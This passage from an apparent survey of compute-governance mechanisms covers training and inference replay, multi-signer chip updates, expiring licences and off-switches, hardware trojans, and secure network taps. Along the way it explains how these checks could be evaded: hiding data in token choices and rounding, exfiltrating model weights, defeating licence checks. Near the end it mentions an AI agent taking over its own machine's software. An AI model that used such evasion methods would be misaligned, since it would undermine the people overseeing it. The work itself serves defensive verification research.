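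*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

where each *g* is a gradient calculated from the data and *u* is a short, simple function. The developer could still pad the code with useless calculations, declare them and use the chips for something else. The working paper considers this especially hard to detect. It also acknowledges that these defences are heuristics, that few experiments have tested them, and that someone may find new attacks.

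Liu and Sharma (2026, *Training Witnesses*) built a system that records every training step and replays a random selection. After each step, it multiplies the weights by a fixed, much smaller matrix and stores a hash of the result. A change that leaves this hash the same has to alter many weights at once, which makes a replay more likely to catch it. The system also links each record to the one before, so the developer can't remove a step unnoticed. A verifier can use the public record to check whether particular data was used in training without learning the training method.

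Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (weights). On a model at the top of that range, training took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. If costs rose in proportion to the extra time, Petrie and Aarne would consider the increase tolerable only with high-level political backing. The system relies on a disguised program that signs the records on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter this program, which is a strong assumption if the developer is a state. A guarantee processor in a secure enclosure could do the signing instead.

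### Re-running inference

Inference needs checking too, because a developer could claim that chips were serving customers when they were training a model. Repeating inference is easier than repeating training, since the weights stay the same. A model usually chooses each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. In their tests, more than 98 per cent of the tokens then matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the verifier could reliably tell whether the provider had secretly used a version of the model compressed to four bits per weight.

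The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of addition depends partly on how many requests the chip processes together. If a verifier tolerates these differences, a cheater can hide messages in the choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheater could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

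Cankaya found that ordinary inference software can give exactly the same result every time, without slower settings, if the developer records five things: the chip model, the weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch. The exceptions were some compressed models, in which parallel calculations add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary CPU. In tests on parts of a small model, Qwen3 4B, it matched every bit of the intermediate results from four types of Nvidia GPU. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also aims to let an auditor reproduce GPU calculations on a CPU.

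Exact replay turns the check into a simple pass or fail, and sampling keeps it cheap. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token and a sample of 3,200 exchanges averaging 6,000 tokens. At two operations per weight and token, the verifier needs

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

About three server CPUs could do this in a day, or at least 30 once the cost of imitating the GPUs' rounding is included.

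Cankaya hasn't shown that the same precision is possible for training, where the software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. An agreement could require software that adds them in a fixed order, which Cankaya reports leading developers already prefer because it makes training more stable and easier to reproduce.

Whoever repeats the work still needs the weights and the data, so they need a place to use them that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need by proving mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, while revealing nothing else about the private inputs. But these proofs take a long time to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, after 23 days of preparation.

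*zkLLMPoT* (2026) greatly reduces the computation needed for a proof of training by covering a single pass through the model instead of every training step. The computation doesn't grow with the length of the run, and the method handled models with about 100 times as many parameters as the largest earlier system in the paper's comparison. But a proof that skips the individual steps can't establish how many there were, so a limit on FLOP would still need a separate count.

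## Who may change the rules: updates, licences and off-switches

As algorithms improve, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP stops fewer dangerous models, so the parties to an agreement will eventually want to lower it. Lowering it on a flexHEG device takes a software update. But whoever can lower the limit to 10²⁵ can also lower it to zero, exempt their own chips, or make every chip report what it is running. Petrie and colleagues leave open who should have this power, and consider options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

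### Approval by several signers

A phone installs an update if the manufacturer has signed it. If guarantee processors worked the same way, one company, or the government with authority over it, could rewrite the rules for everyone. Petrie and Aarne suggest storing the public keys of *n* parties in each processor, so that it would accept an update only if at least *k* of those parties have signed it.

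Suppose five governments, A to E, hold keys, and an update needs signatures from three of them. A proposes an update, and A, B and C sign its hash. The processor computes the hash of the file it has received and checks the signatures against that hash. It ignores signatures from anyone who isn't on its list and counts each signer once, so A can't reach the threshold by signing three times. It installs the update only if it has three valid signatures, and the new rule then applies to D's and E's chips too.

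The choice of *k* is a compromise between two risks:

| Signatures needed, out of 5 | Keys a thief needs to impose a rule | Refusals or lost keys that block all updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six. A higher threshold makes it harder to impose an abusive rule, but easier to block a good one, including a fix for a security flaw.

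The number of approvals required can vary with the type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a set range. For example, three of the five governments might be able to move the FLOP limit anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, while any other change would take four. The EU's AI Act offers a legal precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that the European Commission can revise the Act's FLOP thresholds without full approval from Parliament.

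An update can also change the list of signers, for instance to admit a new country or replace a stolen key. If three signatures were enough for this, A, B and C could remove D and E from the list and decide everything without them. They could do the same by replacing the program that counts signatures, so replacing it should require at least as many signatures as changing the list.

Governments may also want to know which updates the others have signed in secret. A government can prove that it approved an update by showing its signature. Proving that it has not signed any other update is much harder, and Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the government's key.

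### Why permission has to expire

If a chip only has to support claims about its use, its owner can install updates at any time or not at all. The attestation shows which version of the rules the chip was running, so a treaty partner can reject a certificate issued under last year's rules. Optional updates aren't enough for enforcement, because an owner can keep the old version to avoid a new limit and continue doing larger runs.

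A regulator cannot rely on sending the chip a command to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block the command. Petrie and colleagues therefore consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch. The chip stops when its licence runs out, and an owner who cuts the connection only prevents the next licence from arriving.

Petrie and Aarne would use the same licences to force updates by including a minimum version number in each one. Suppose a chip is running version 7 of the rules on a licence that expires on 31 March, and the parties approve version 8 on 1 January. The next licence requires version 8, so the owner has to install it by the end of March or lose use of the chip. Licences don't need an internet connection, because someone can carry them into the building on a drive.

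In this example, the owner can ignore the new rule for three months. In that time, 1,000 Vera Rubin racks running at peak rate could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for 200 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. A one-day licence would still leave enough time for two such runs.

Shorter licences close the gap but create more work for operators and leave less time to restore a broken link to the licensing authority. For data centres that stay offline for security, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, one-way connections that could deliver frequent licences without letting data out by the same route.

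The chip also needs a reliable way to measure time. If it counts its own clock cycles instead of using a secure clock, an owner can leave chips idle and save up permission for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to make this harder.

### Offline licensing through firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a licensing system for chips that owners already have. The system needs only a firmware update, provided the chip has secure boot, rollback protection and some memory that the owner can't easily alter. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three.

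A licence is a small signed file that identifies the chip and contains a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. When the chip starts, it checks that:

1. the licence is for this chip;
2. the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before;
3. the allowance is a sensible number, for instance not negative;
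4. the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

The chip then records the serial number and starts counting down. At zero it stops and checks for another licence. Switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current licence.

An owner who could restore an earlier state of the chip's memory could use the same licence forever. Petrie therefore suggests recording used licences in fuses that can't be reset. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare, which limits how often it can take a new licence. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would allow a new licence every 11 days over a three-year life, and 20 fuses one every 55 days. A chip with few spare fuses would need longer licences, so new rules would take longer to come into effect. The chip could instead generate a random number each time it starts and have the regulator sign it.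 This requires no record of past licences, but the chip can't finish starting until the regulator has answered.

Owners might also hoard licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before granting more.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months. The work is probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the firmware doesn't have to distinguish between workloads. Petrie would not let chip manufacturers decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest, but manufacturers could deliver the licences through their existing servers.

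The main weakness of firmware licences is physical security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers licences on current chips very unlikely to withstand attack by a state, although security cameras or other tamper evidence might help. Firmware licensing is more promising against smugglers, who have fewer resources and would have to defeat the check on thousands of chips.

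### Embedded off-switches

The firmware design depends on one check per chip. Petrie's 2025 design relies instead on thousands of small security blocks, and 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

Each block verifies its own licences. Whenever the chip is switched on, the block's allowance starts at zero. The block generates a nonce (a 128-bit random number) and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. An old licence doesn't work because the nonce is different every time. The blocks hold only the authority's public key, so an attacker who scans the chip finds no secret.

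Having thousands of blocks makes the chip much harder to unlock. A well-timed voltage disturbance might fool one signature check, but the blocks could run their checks at random times. Cutting the blocks out would take thousands of precise edits right beside transistors the chip needs. Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block on one chip, including some with different cryptography and some with none, in case an attacker finds a flaw in one design.

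The nonces could be a security concern. A chip with 10,000 blocks, each sending a 16-byte nonce, would send out 160 kilobytes per renewal. (Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes fits roughly 1,000 blocks.) If 100,000 such chips renewed their licences daily, the data centre would export 16 gigabytes of random numbers a day. Encrypted data looks just like random numbers, so the operator would need some assurance that the chips weren't using the nonces to leak secrets.

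Petrie would build the authority's public key permanently into the circuit. This would prevent anyone from substituting another key, but the parties also couldn't replace a stolen key or change who grants permission for those blocks. Giving each batch of chips different keys would limit the damage from a theft, but the founding members of an agreement would still control those chips for as long as they worked.

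Ansari says embedded off-switches still need research and development. Manufacturers would then need years to add them to new accelerators and replace the old ones.

### A minimum that nobody can revoke

Anyone who can withhold a licence has power over the chip's owner, and might use it for reasons unrelated to safety. Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting this power with a baseline ruleset, which the chip would return to when its licence or its current rules expire. They compare it to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee some kinds of computation permanently.

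The baseline could allow any workload on a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside. Petrie and colleagues argue that restricting so little computing power would achieve little, because malicious actors can get that much elsewhere. The baseline could also allow workloads that an authority has signed as safe, such as inference on an approved model with its safeguards in place. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a dispute between governments. Most inference chips might never need a licence, and only developers would have to apply for one.

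The drawback is that nobody can force owners to accept a change to the baseline, so its flaws would be permanent. If the baseline allowed clusters of up to 100 chips but failed to count chips that exchange data through their CPUs, an owner who discovered this could let the licences lapse and build a cluster of any size. The authorities could repair the flaw only with the owner's cooperation. A model that an authority approved as safe might also prove dangerous years later. If each state could approve workloads by itself, it could exempt its own projects.

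Choosing the baseline is also difficult, because a generous one leaves little to govern and a very low one barely protects owners. Ansari describes a scheme in RAND's working paper that avoids complicated rules by cutting an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its performance. But the owner of 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000, while someone with ten would have almost nothing.

### Treaties enforced by signatures

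*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG report, compares two kinds of treaty. In a verification-based agreement, states use the hardware to prove that they are complying, but the chips don't block anything. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce rules that the states can change only jointly. A state then can't leave overnight, although one that makes its own chips could start producing unrestricted ones.

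In the simplest proposed ruleset-based agreement, every approver must sign each rule change. The approvers would be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could share one key. Each version of the rules expires after, say, three months, but a majority can extend it if the approvers can't agree on the next one.

Aarne and Petrie chose unanimity because a majority could otherwise change the rules to harm one country, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that only that country uses. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes to veto it. Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few. With five votes and three needed, a state with two votes can't stop the other three. But under unanimity, the approver most willing to take risks can block any stricter rule, and agreement takes longer while AI is changing quickly.

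Extensions can be abused too. If they also needed every signature, one approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. This would be most dangerous if that approver had secretly defeated the restrictions on its own chips, because only its rivals' chips would stop working. If a single signature were enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for a hidden data centre. Requiring a majority reduces both dangers, but with three approvers, any two could still threaten to shut down the third's chips by refusing to sign.

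Attestation could show which version each chip is running, but a state might hide chips in a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

Some states might want to be able to shut down a rival's chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a co-processor that needs a continuing signed certificate from a counterparty. If each bloc had this power over the other, a country falling behind could use it to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. Aarne and Petrie think such a veto would be more acceptable if it covered only chips for research and development, while chips running finished models kept a guaranteed baseline.

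They use a simple model to ask when a state would break the agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth nothing. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both with probability *p*. If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability *q*. Breaking it doesn't pay as long as

*W*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1

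With *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, the agreement is stable if *q* is below 0.74. These values are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If winning is worth 2, the limit on *q* falls to 0.56, so a modest head start would make cheating attractive.

Enforcing an agreement through the chips themselves may increase a violator's head start. When a state breaks a verification-based agreement, its rival can respond as soon as it finds out. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the rival must first unlock its own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification-based agreements would probably be more stable, unless a violation lasting only hours could be decisive, which they consider unlikely at present.

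Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, which give nobody power over another party's chips. A state irreversibly locks its own devices into a set of rules for a fixed period and proves to the other side that it has done so. If both sides promise to renew well before the period ends, a missed renewal serves as a warning. The two sides could also take turns committing a small part of their chips at a time, so that neither has to commit all of its chips first.

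### Stolen keys, coercion and mass shutdown

A thief with enough stolen licensing keys could keep any number of smuggled chips running. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of them, and keeping the keys in certified security modules. In the firmware design, however, these measures don't prevent someone with the manufacturer's key from signing firmware that omits the licence check. A rogue employee could also defeat the check by hiding a flaw in the official firmware.

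If the authorities lost all their licensing keys, the chips would stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions. Each backup is another target for thieves, which is a further reason to divide authority among several signers.

A licensing authority can coerce a rival by refusing to renew its licences until the rival makes a political concession. Ansari considers this the principal objection to remote disablement, because many states would not accept a single point of geopolitical leverage. Aarne and Petrie reply that a licence could be valid with a signature from any one of several major states. A chip would then stop only if all of them refused to sign, but any one of them could also keep an ally's forbidden project running.

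Ansari found no detailed design for shared control of this kind and no prototype of multiparty approval for training runs. One unanswered question is what should happen when a signer doesn't respond. If silence counts as refusal, a network failure could shut down the chips, but if it counts as consent, an owner could get permission by blocking the signer's messages.

Within a country, the people affected could share the decision. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes tying a deployed AI agent's computing licence to a vote in which people pay to support or oppose it. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who pay 4 units each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who pays 36 scores only 36, so many small payments can outweigh a large one. More support gives the agent more computing, up to a safety ceiling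 that voters can't raise. The scheme excludes agents that could cause irreversible harm. The main unsolved problem Chandra and colleagues identify is that the agent could manipulate voters.

A mass shutdown may be deliberate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes offline licensing in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting dangerous training runs worldwide. A shutdown triggered by a mistake or an attack could do enormous damage, so it matters whether the chips can be switched back on.

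*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that regularly checks whether a chip is in an approved region. Honest chips fail about one check in 1,000 because of ordinary delays. An earlier design erased a key after a failure, so the chip could never start again. At that failure rate, only 37 per cent of honest chips would still work after 1,000 checks. *5G CATS* replaces the erasure with short "execution leases". A chip that fails a check stops when its lease expires and resumes after the next successful check. The authority investigates only if a chip fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks, which would happen to an honest chip in about one in a million sets of 1,000 checks.

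An authority can also limit the effect of an outage by staggering licence expiry dates. If 30-day licences expire evenly over the month, a one-day failure at the licensing office stops about 3 per cent of the chips. But a deliberate pause would then take 30 days to reach them all.

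## Whether rival parties can trust the same chip

Requiring several signatures for each update protects a guarantee processor's rules only if nobody has built a backdoor into the chip. An owner fears a backdoor that would let the processor beside every accelerator copy model weights to a foreign government, or let that government switch the machines off. A verifier fears one that would make the processor sign a false certificate whenever someone sends it a secret code. Both have to accept the same chip, although one of them may have designed it, manufactured it or have authority over the company that did.

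### Open designs, reprogrammable chips and voting

Petrie and Aarne start with an open design. Experts from every country could check the circuit plans and code for backdoors, then scan randomly chosen finished chips for changes made during manufacture. Petrie and colleagues add that all parties should be able to monitor the supply chain to their own satisfaction.

Some or all of the checking could also run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose buyer decides after manufacture how its circuits connect. The factory doesn't know which part of the chip will hold the signing key or count the signatures, so it can't easily plant a change that affects them. The buyer can also switch between layouts that do the same job. An FPGA's regular structure might make it easier to scan. The protection is incomplete because some features, such as the positions of inputs and outputs, are the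 same in every layout, as Cankaya and colleagues note.

The Infodas SDoT network card, developed in Germany, works on this principle. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a secure facility configures the card's FPGA after manufacture, and the card is approved for German, EU and NATO information classified SECRET. One alliance therefore trusts such a device, but its members never had to convince an adversary to trust it.

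Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and using the majority's output when they disagree. (They write "¾ voting", apparently a mistake for two out of three.) Engineers already run processors in parallel to catch random faults in safety-critical machines, but voting protects less well against deliberate faults. If one processor came from the United States, one from China and one from a third country, the third would decide the result whenever the American and Chinese processors disagreed. Both sides would therefore have to trust its manufacturer, and both would have a motive to corrupt it.

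Voting also does not keep the developer's data secret, although it protects the processors' decisions. All three processors read that data, and one could leak it through a hidden channel while voting with the majority every time. Petrie and Aarne themselves warn that one compromised processor might be enough to sabotage the accelerator.

### What chip scans can miss

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. No update can remove it from the finished circuits. Ruhr University Bochum's *detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how Endres Puschner and colleagues tested whether scans could find such changes. One team made small alterations to the layouts of four chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Another team compared the layouts with electron-microscope images of the manufactured chips and missed some alterations on the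 28-nanometre chip. The researchers hoped that better images and machine learning would solve this.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to test whether better equipment would be enough. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. In an image taken from the back of the chip, a cell's most distinctive feature is its pattern of vias, the vertical connections between layers. The researchers combined 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the patterns.

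In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns. Most of these pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0. Sharper images of the vias would not help anyone distinguish the two cells in a pair.

Swapping a few such cells can defeat a processor's security. Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of a small processor so the circuit that checks programs' privileges approved every program. This took two swaps at 28 nanometres and three at 65, with no new wiring. They didn't manufacture the altered chips. In a guarantee processor, a similar change could let unauthorised software read the signing key.

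They also found that if designers avoid the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs, an attacker has no lookalikes to swap in. In the 28-nanometre design, this worsened area, speed and power by less than 0.05 per cent each. Their method of comparing vias also detected every alteration in the original experiment, although it raised more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip.

These results concern an attacker who can only swap one standard cell for another. A malicious factory could instead change the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without adding or moving any part of the circuit. Some imaging methods can reveal this, but covering a whole chip with them would be expensive. Leading AI chips also have features much smaller than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink. A guarantee processor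 with larger features would be easier to inspect, but would have difficulty reaching the speed that Petrie and Aarne want for rechecking calculations.

High-resolution scanning usually destroys the chip, so inspectors usually can't scan the chips that will be used. A trojan in the factory's mask would affect every chip made with it, so scanning one chip could reveal it if it were visible. If someone replaced some of the finished chips with altered ones, inspectors would need a larger sample. If 1 per cent of the chips were altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

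*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the countermeasures and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and verification by neutral organisations. Petrie and colleagues turned to hardware because they doubted that rival powers could agree on a neutral inspector. But an inspector of guarantee processors would have an easier job, since it would examine an open design rather than the developers' secrets.

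### The arms-control precedent

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. To confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design, they need a device that measures the object and displays only yes or no. Each side distrusts any device the other has built. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, reports that researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties and failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

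The precedent is discouraging for flexHEG, because a processor that can evaluate any rule is far more complex than a device that gives one yes-or-no answer. But Petrie and Aarne require only that most actors would lose more than they gained by cheating, which is a lower standard than proving that a chip has no vulnerabilities. Countries also signed nuclear treaties without such electronics. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers some possible AI agreements about as verifiable as similar past agreements on sensitive or dual-use technology.

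Cankaya concludes that researchers should give very low priority to general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust, and should instead build systems in which each side's devices check the other's.

### Each side watches the other's equipment

Cankaya and colleagues propose boundary taps that hash a data centre's outside traffic for later audits. In their design, called the Secure Gateway Device, the prover (the data centre's owner) and the verifier both supply processors, and neither has to trust the other's. Each side gets a copy of what the other's equipment sends.

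An optical splitter makes the copies. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one passes into the other. It has no transistors or software, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, prevents the observer from interfering. When the verifier's processor sends out a hash, the prover receives a copy, recomputes the hash from the original data and confirms that nothing else went out.

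Hashing alone wouldn't stop an owner from smuggling out data. Each packet has a header with some fields that the sender can fill in freely, and the owner could hide messages in them. The gateway therefore overwrites these fields. It can set some to zero, but others have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. Whoever chose the random values could hide messages there too, so the two sides generate them together:

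1. Each side picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, each side reveals its number. The hash shows that it hasn't switched to a different one.
3. Both combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match.

If the prover picks 1011 and the verifier picks 0110, the result is 1101. The numbers used in practice are much longer, since anyone could work out a four-bit number from its hash. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its own number before seeing the other's. The two sides prepare these values in bulk and use them in strict order, so no packet has to wait for a value to be generated.

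### A packet's path through the gateway

Suppose a chatbot's answer leaves the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues would place the gateway between the internal network and the equipment that handles encryption for the internet, where the traffic is usually readable. If it is still encrypted there, the owner stores the keys so that auditors can read it later. The answer goes through these stages:

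1. An active warden, a device that rewrites traffic in transit, fills the free header fields with the prepared values. It keeps a table of the originals so that replies reach the right destination. Both sides check its output through splitters.
2. The warden holds the packets briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule and in a standard order. This removes most messages hidden in their timing or order. Because the warden sends a fresh light signal, it also removes anything hidden in the light itself.
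3. The verifier's processor computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets, leaving out the headers.
4. The hash passes through another re-timing device, which the prover controls, so that the verifier's processor can't send signals through timing. The verifier checks through a splitter that this device hasn't altered the hash.
5. The verifier stores the hash. The prover checks its own copy and stores the original data. Both note the time.

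The verifier might try to guess the data behind a hash. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a standard format, the verifier could hash every token and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could identify meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing about 100 packets together.

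### Answering a challenge

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and two successive answers have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges it, the prover has to supply both prompts, the parts of the answers that the hash covers and a record of where they fit. A separate facility then re-runs the model and checks that the output gives the same hash.

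That facility has to run complex software on secret data, so the parties again need a reason to trust it. In Cankaya's plan, each side has its own computer there, and both computers perform the same check. The verifier's challenges arrive over a one-way link, and a verdict leaves only if the computers agree. A malicious computer could still leak one bit by causing a deliberate mismatch, so the parties would need to limit such faults. They would also need to tell cheating from ordinary errors, such as a bit flipped by chance, but Cankaya leaves open how they would do so.

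### What the gateway depends on

The prover has to keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with every token in a 200-byte message. This gives

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,260 petabytes a year

Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, since the owner could store only the tokens and reconstruct the rest of each message. But the owner would still have to keep customers' conversations, which may conflict with privacy law in some countries.

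The facility also has to reproduce the model's output exactly. Otherwise, messages could be hidden in rounding differences, which Cankaya and colleagues consider by far the largest remaining leak through the gateway. They report that in April 2026 DeepSeek published software that makes inference exactly repeatable for a leading mixture-of-experts model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

Smaller leaks would remain even with exact replay. An owner could leak data by faking a hardware failure and choosing when an answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about a kilobit a day, or about 150 characters, from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. That is too little to move a model, but it might be enough for the conclusion of a hidden calculation.

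The gateway does not limit secret messages going into the data centre. Cankaya explains in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that it is difficult to rewrite users' prompts without changing their meaning or harming the service. An owner could therefore send in hidden instructions to train a forbidden model, and the gateway could not stop the run. Even if the data centre's link to the outside were cut, jobs already inside could continue. The gateway is meant to keep the model from leaving, so it does little to prevent the owner from using the model inside the data centre.

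Taps inside the data centre would catch more than taps at its boundary. Cankaya estimates that they would account for 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's total cost, compared with less than 0.01 per cent for boundary taps. They could record only a sample of the traffic between accelerators, and optical splitters don't work on the copper cables inside an NVL72 rack. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so an entire training run could take place in one pod without its traffic crossing a tap between pods.

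Nobody has yet demonstrated the complete gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, but Cankaya expects a data centre with 100,000 GPUs to need up to 400 gigabits a second. The individual parts are better proven. Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, uses dozens of FPGA-based taps to record trading traffic. Some traders have a motive to deceive those taps, but they don't run the exchange's network, whereas the prover would run the data centre.

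### Stopping data from bypassing the taps

An owner might also send data around the gateway, for example by radio, sound, power cables or cooling water. MIRI proposes tolerating a leak of a few kilobits a second because stopping all leakage would be far more expensive. At 5 kilobits a second, moving a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years.

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate *C* at which a channel can carry data:

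*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *B* is the range of frequencies available, *S* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power. Defenders can weaken the signal with shielding and add noise by jamming. To limit a channel with a frequency range of one gigahertz to one kilobit a second, they must make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

In MIRI's example, a metal enclosure surrounds a group of eight racks, and the openings for air and cables have bends that block radio waves. A jammer inside the enclosure produces noise that the owner can't predict. The verifier's sensor has the jamming pattern, so it can subtract the noise and check for other signals. Filters block most signals on the power cables, and insulation under the racks absorbs vibration. The cooling water falls through open air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and exposes any cable hidden in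 the pipes. Inspectors also make unannounced visits and take some machines apart to look for hidden transmitters.

MIRI estimates the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and dismantling ten racks could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars. These estimates come from a three-week study, and the price of the power filters is especially uncertain. MIRI expects governments would want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

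The defences are suited to catching an owner who cheats while trying to appear compliant, because that owner has to get past every layer with each violation and inspectors need to catch only one. But a state that has openly left the treaty could send the inspectors home and remove the taps.

### FlexHEG or a gateway

| | FlexHEG | Secure Gateway Device |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Secrets stay beside the accelerator, and only a short signed statement leaves | Hashes leave, but the owner must store the original data and submit samples for checking |
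| Enforcement | Can block a job if the accelerator depends on the guarantee processor | Cannot stop a job |
| Speed | 3.7 to 7.9 years for the built-in version, less for a retrofit | Needs no new accelerators; Cankaya's target is weeks or months |
| Trust | Both sides must trust the same processor | Each side trusts its own processors, and both inspect the splitters and monitor the building |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that the built-in version would require one to four years to change the leading accelerator designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones. Cankaya's target is an untested design requirement, and the gateway would need guards, sensors and inspectors at every site.

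The gateway still looks like the better option for verifying a treaty signed in the next few years. Inspecting glass fibres and guarding buildings are familiar tasks, while nobody has found a way to prove that a complex chip has no backdoor. States that want accelerators to block forbidden jobs would need a guarantee processor or some other control on the chips.

Some of the gateway's methods could make a guarantee processor easier to accept. Cankaya notes that splitters can monitor any device with suitable fibre-optic links, so an owner could use them to check what a guarantee processor in the NIC sends out. That would reduce the owner's fear of leaks, but the verifier would still have to trust the processor to block forbidden jobs.

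## What simulations and laboratory tests have shown

Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind a guarantee processor without building one. They have simulated a chip that slows down on command and used ordinary GPUs to test whether network traffic, performance counters, power draw or response times can reveal what a chip is doing. Most of this work dates from 2026, and the hardware experiments used one to eight GPUs at a time.

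### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip that stops when its licence expires also stops any harmless work. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing the chip down instead. They are mainly worried about an AI agent that takes control of the software on its own machine, so they put the throttle in circuits that software can't reach. When throttled, the agent would have to work more slowly or switch to a weaker model.

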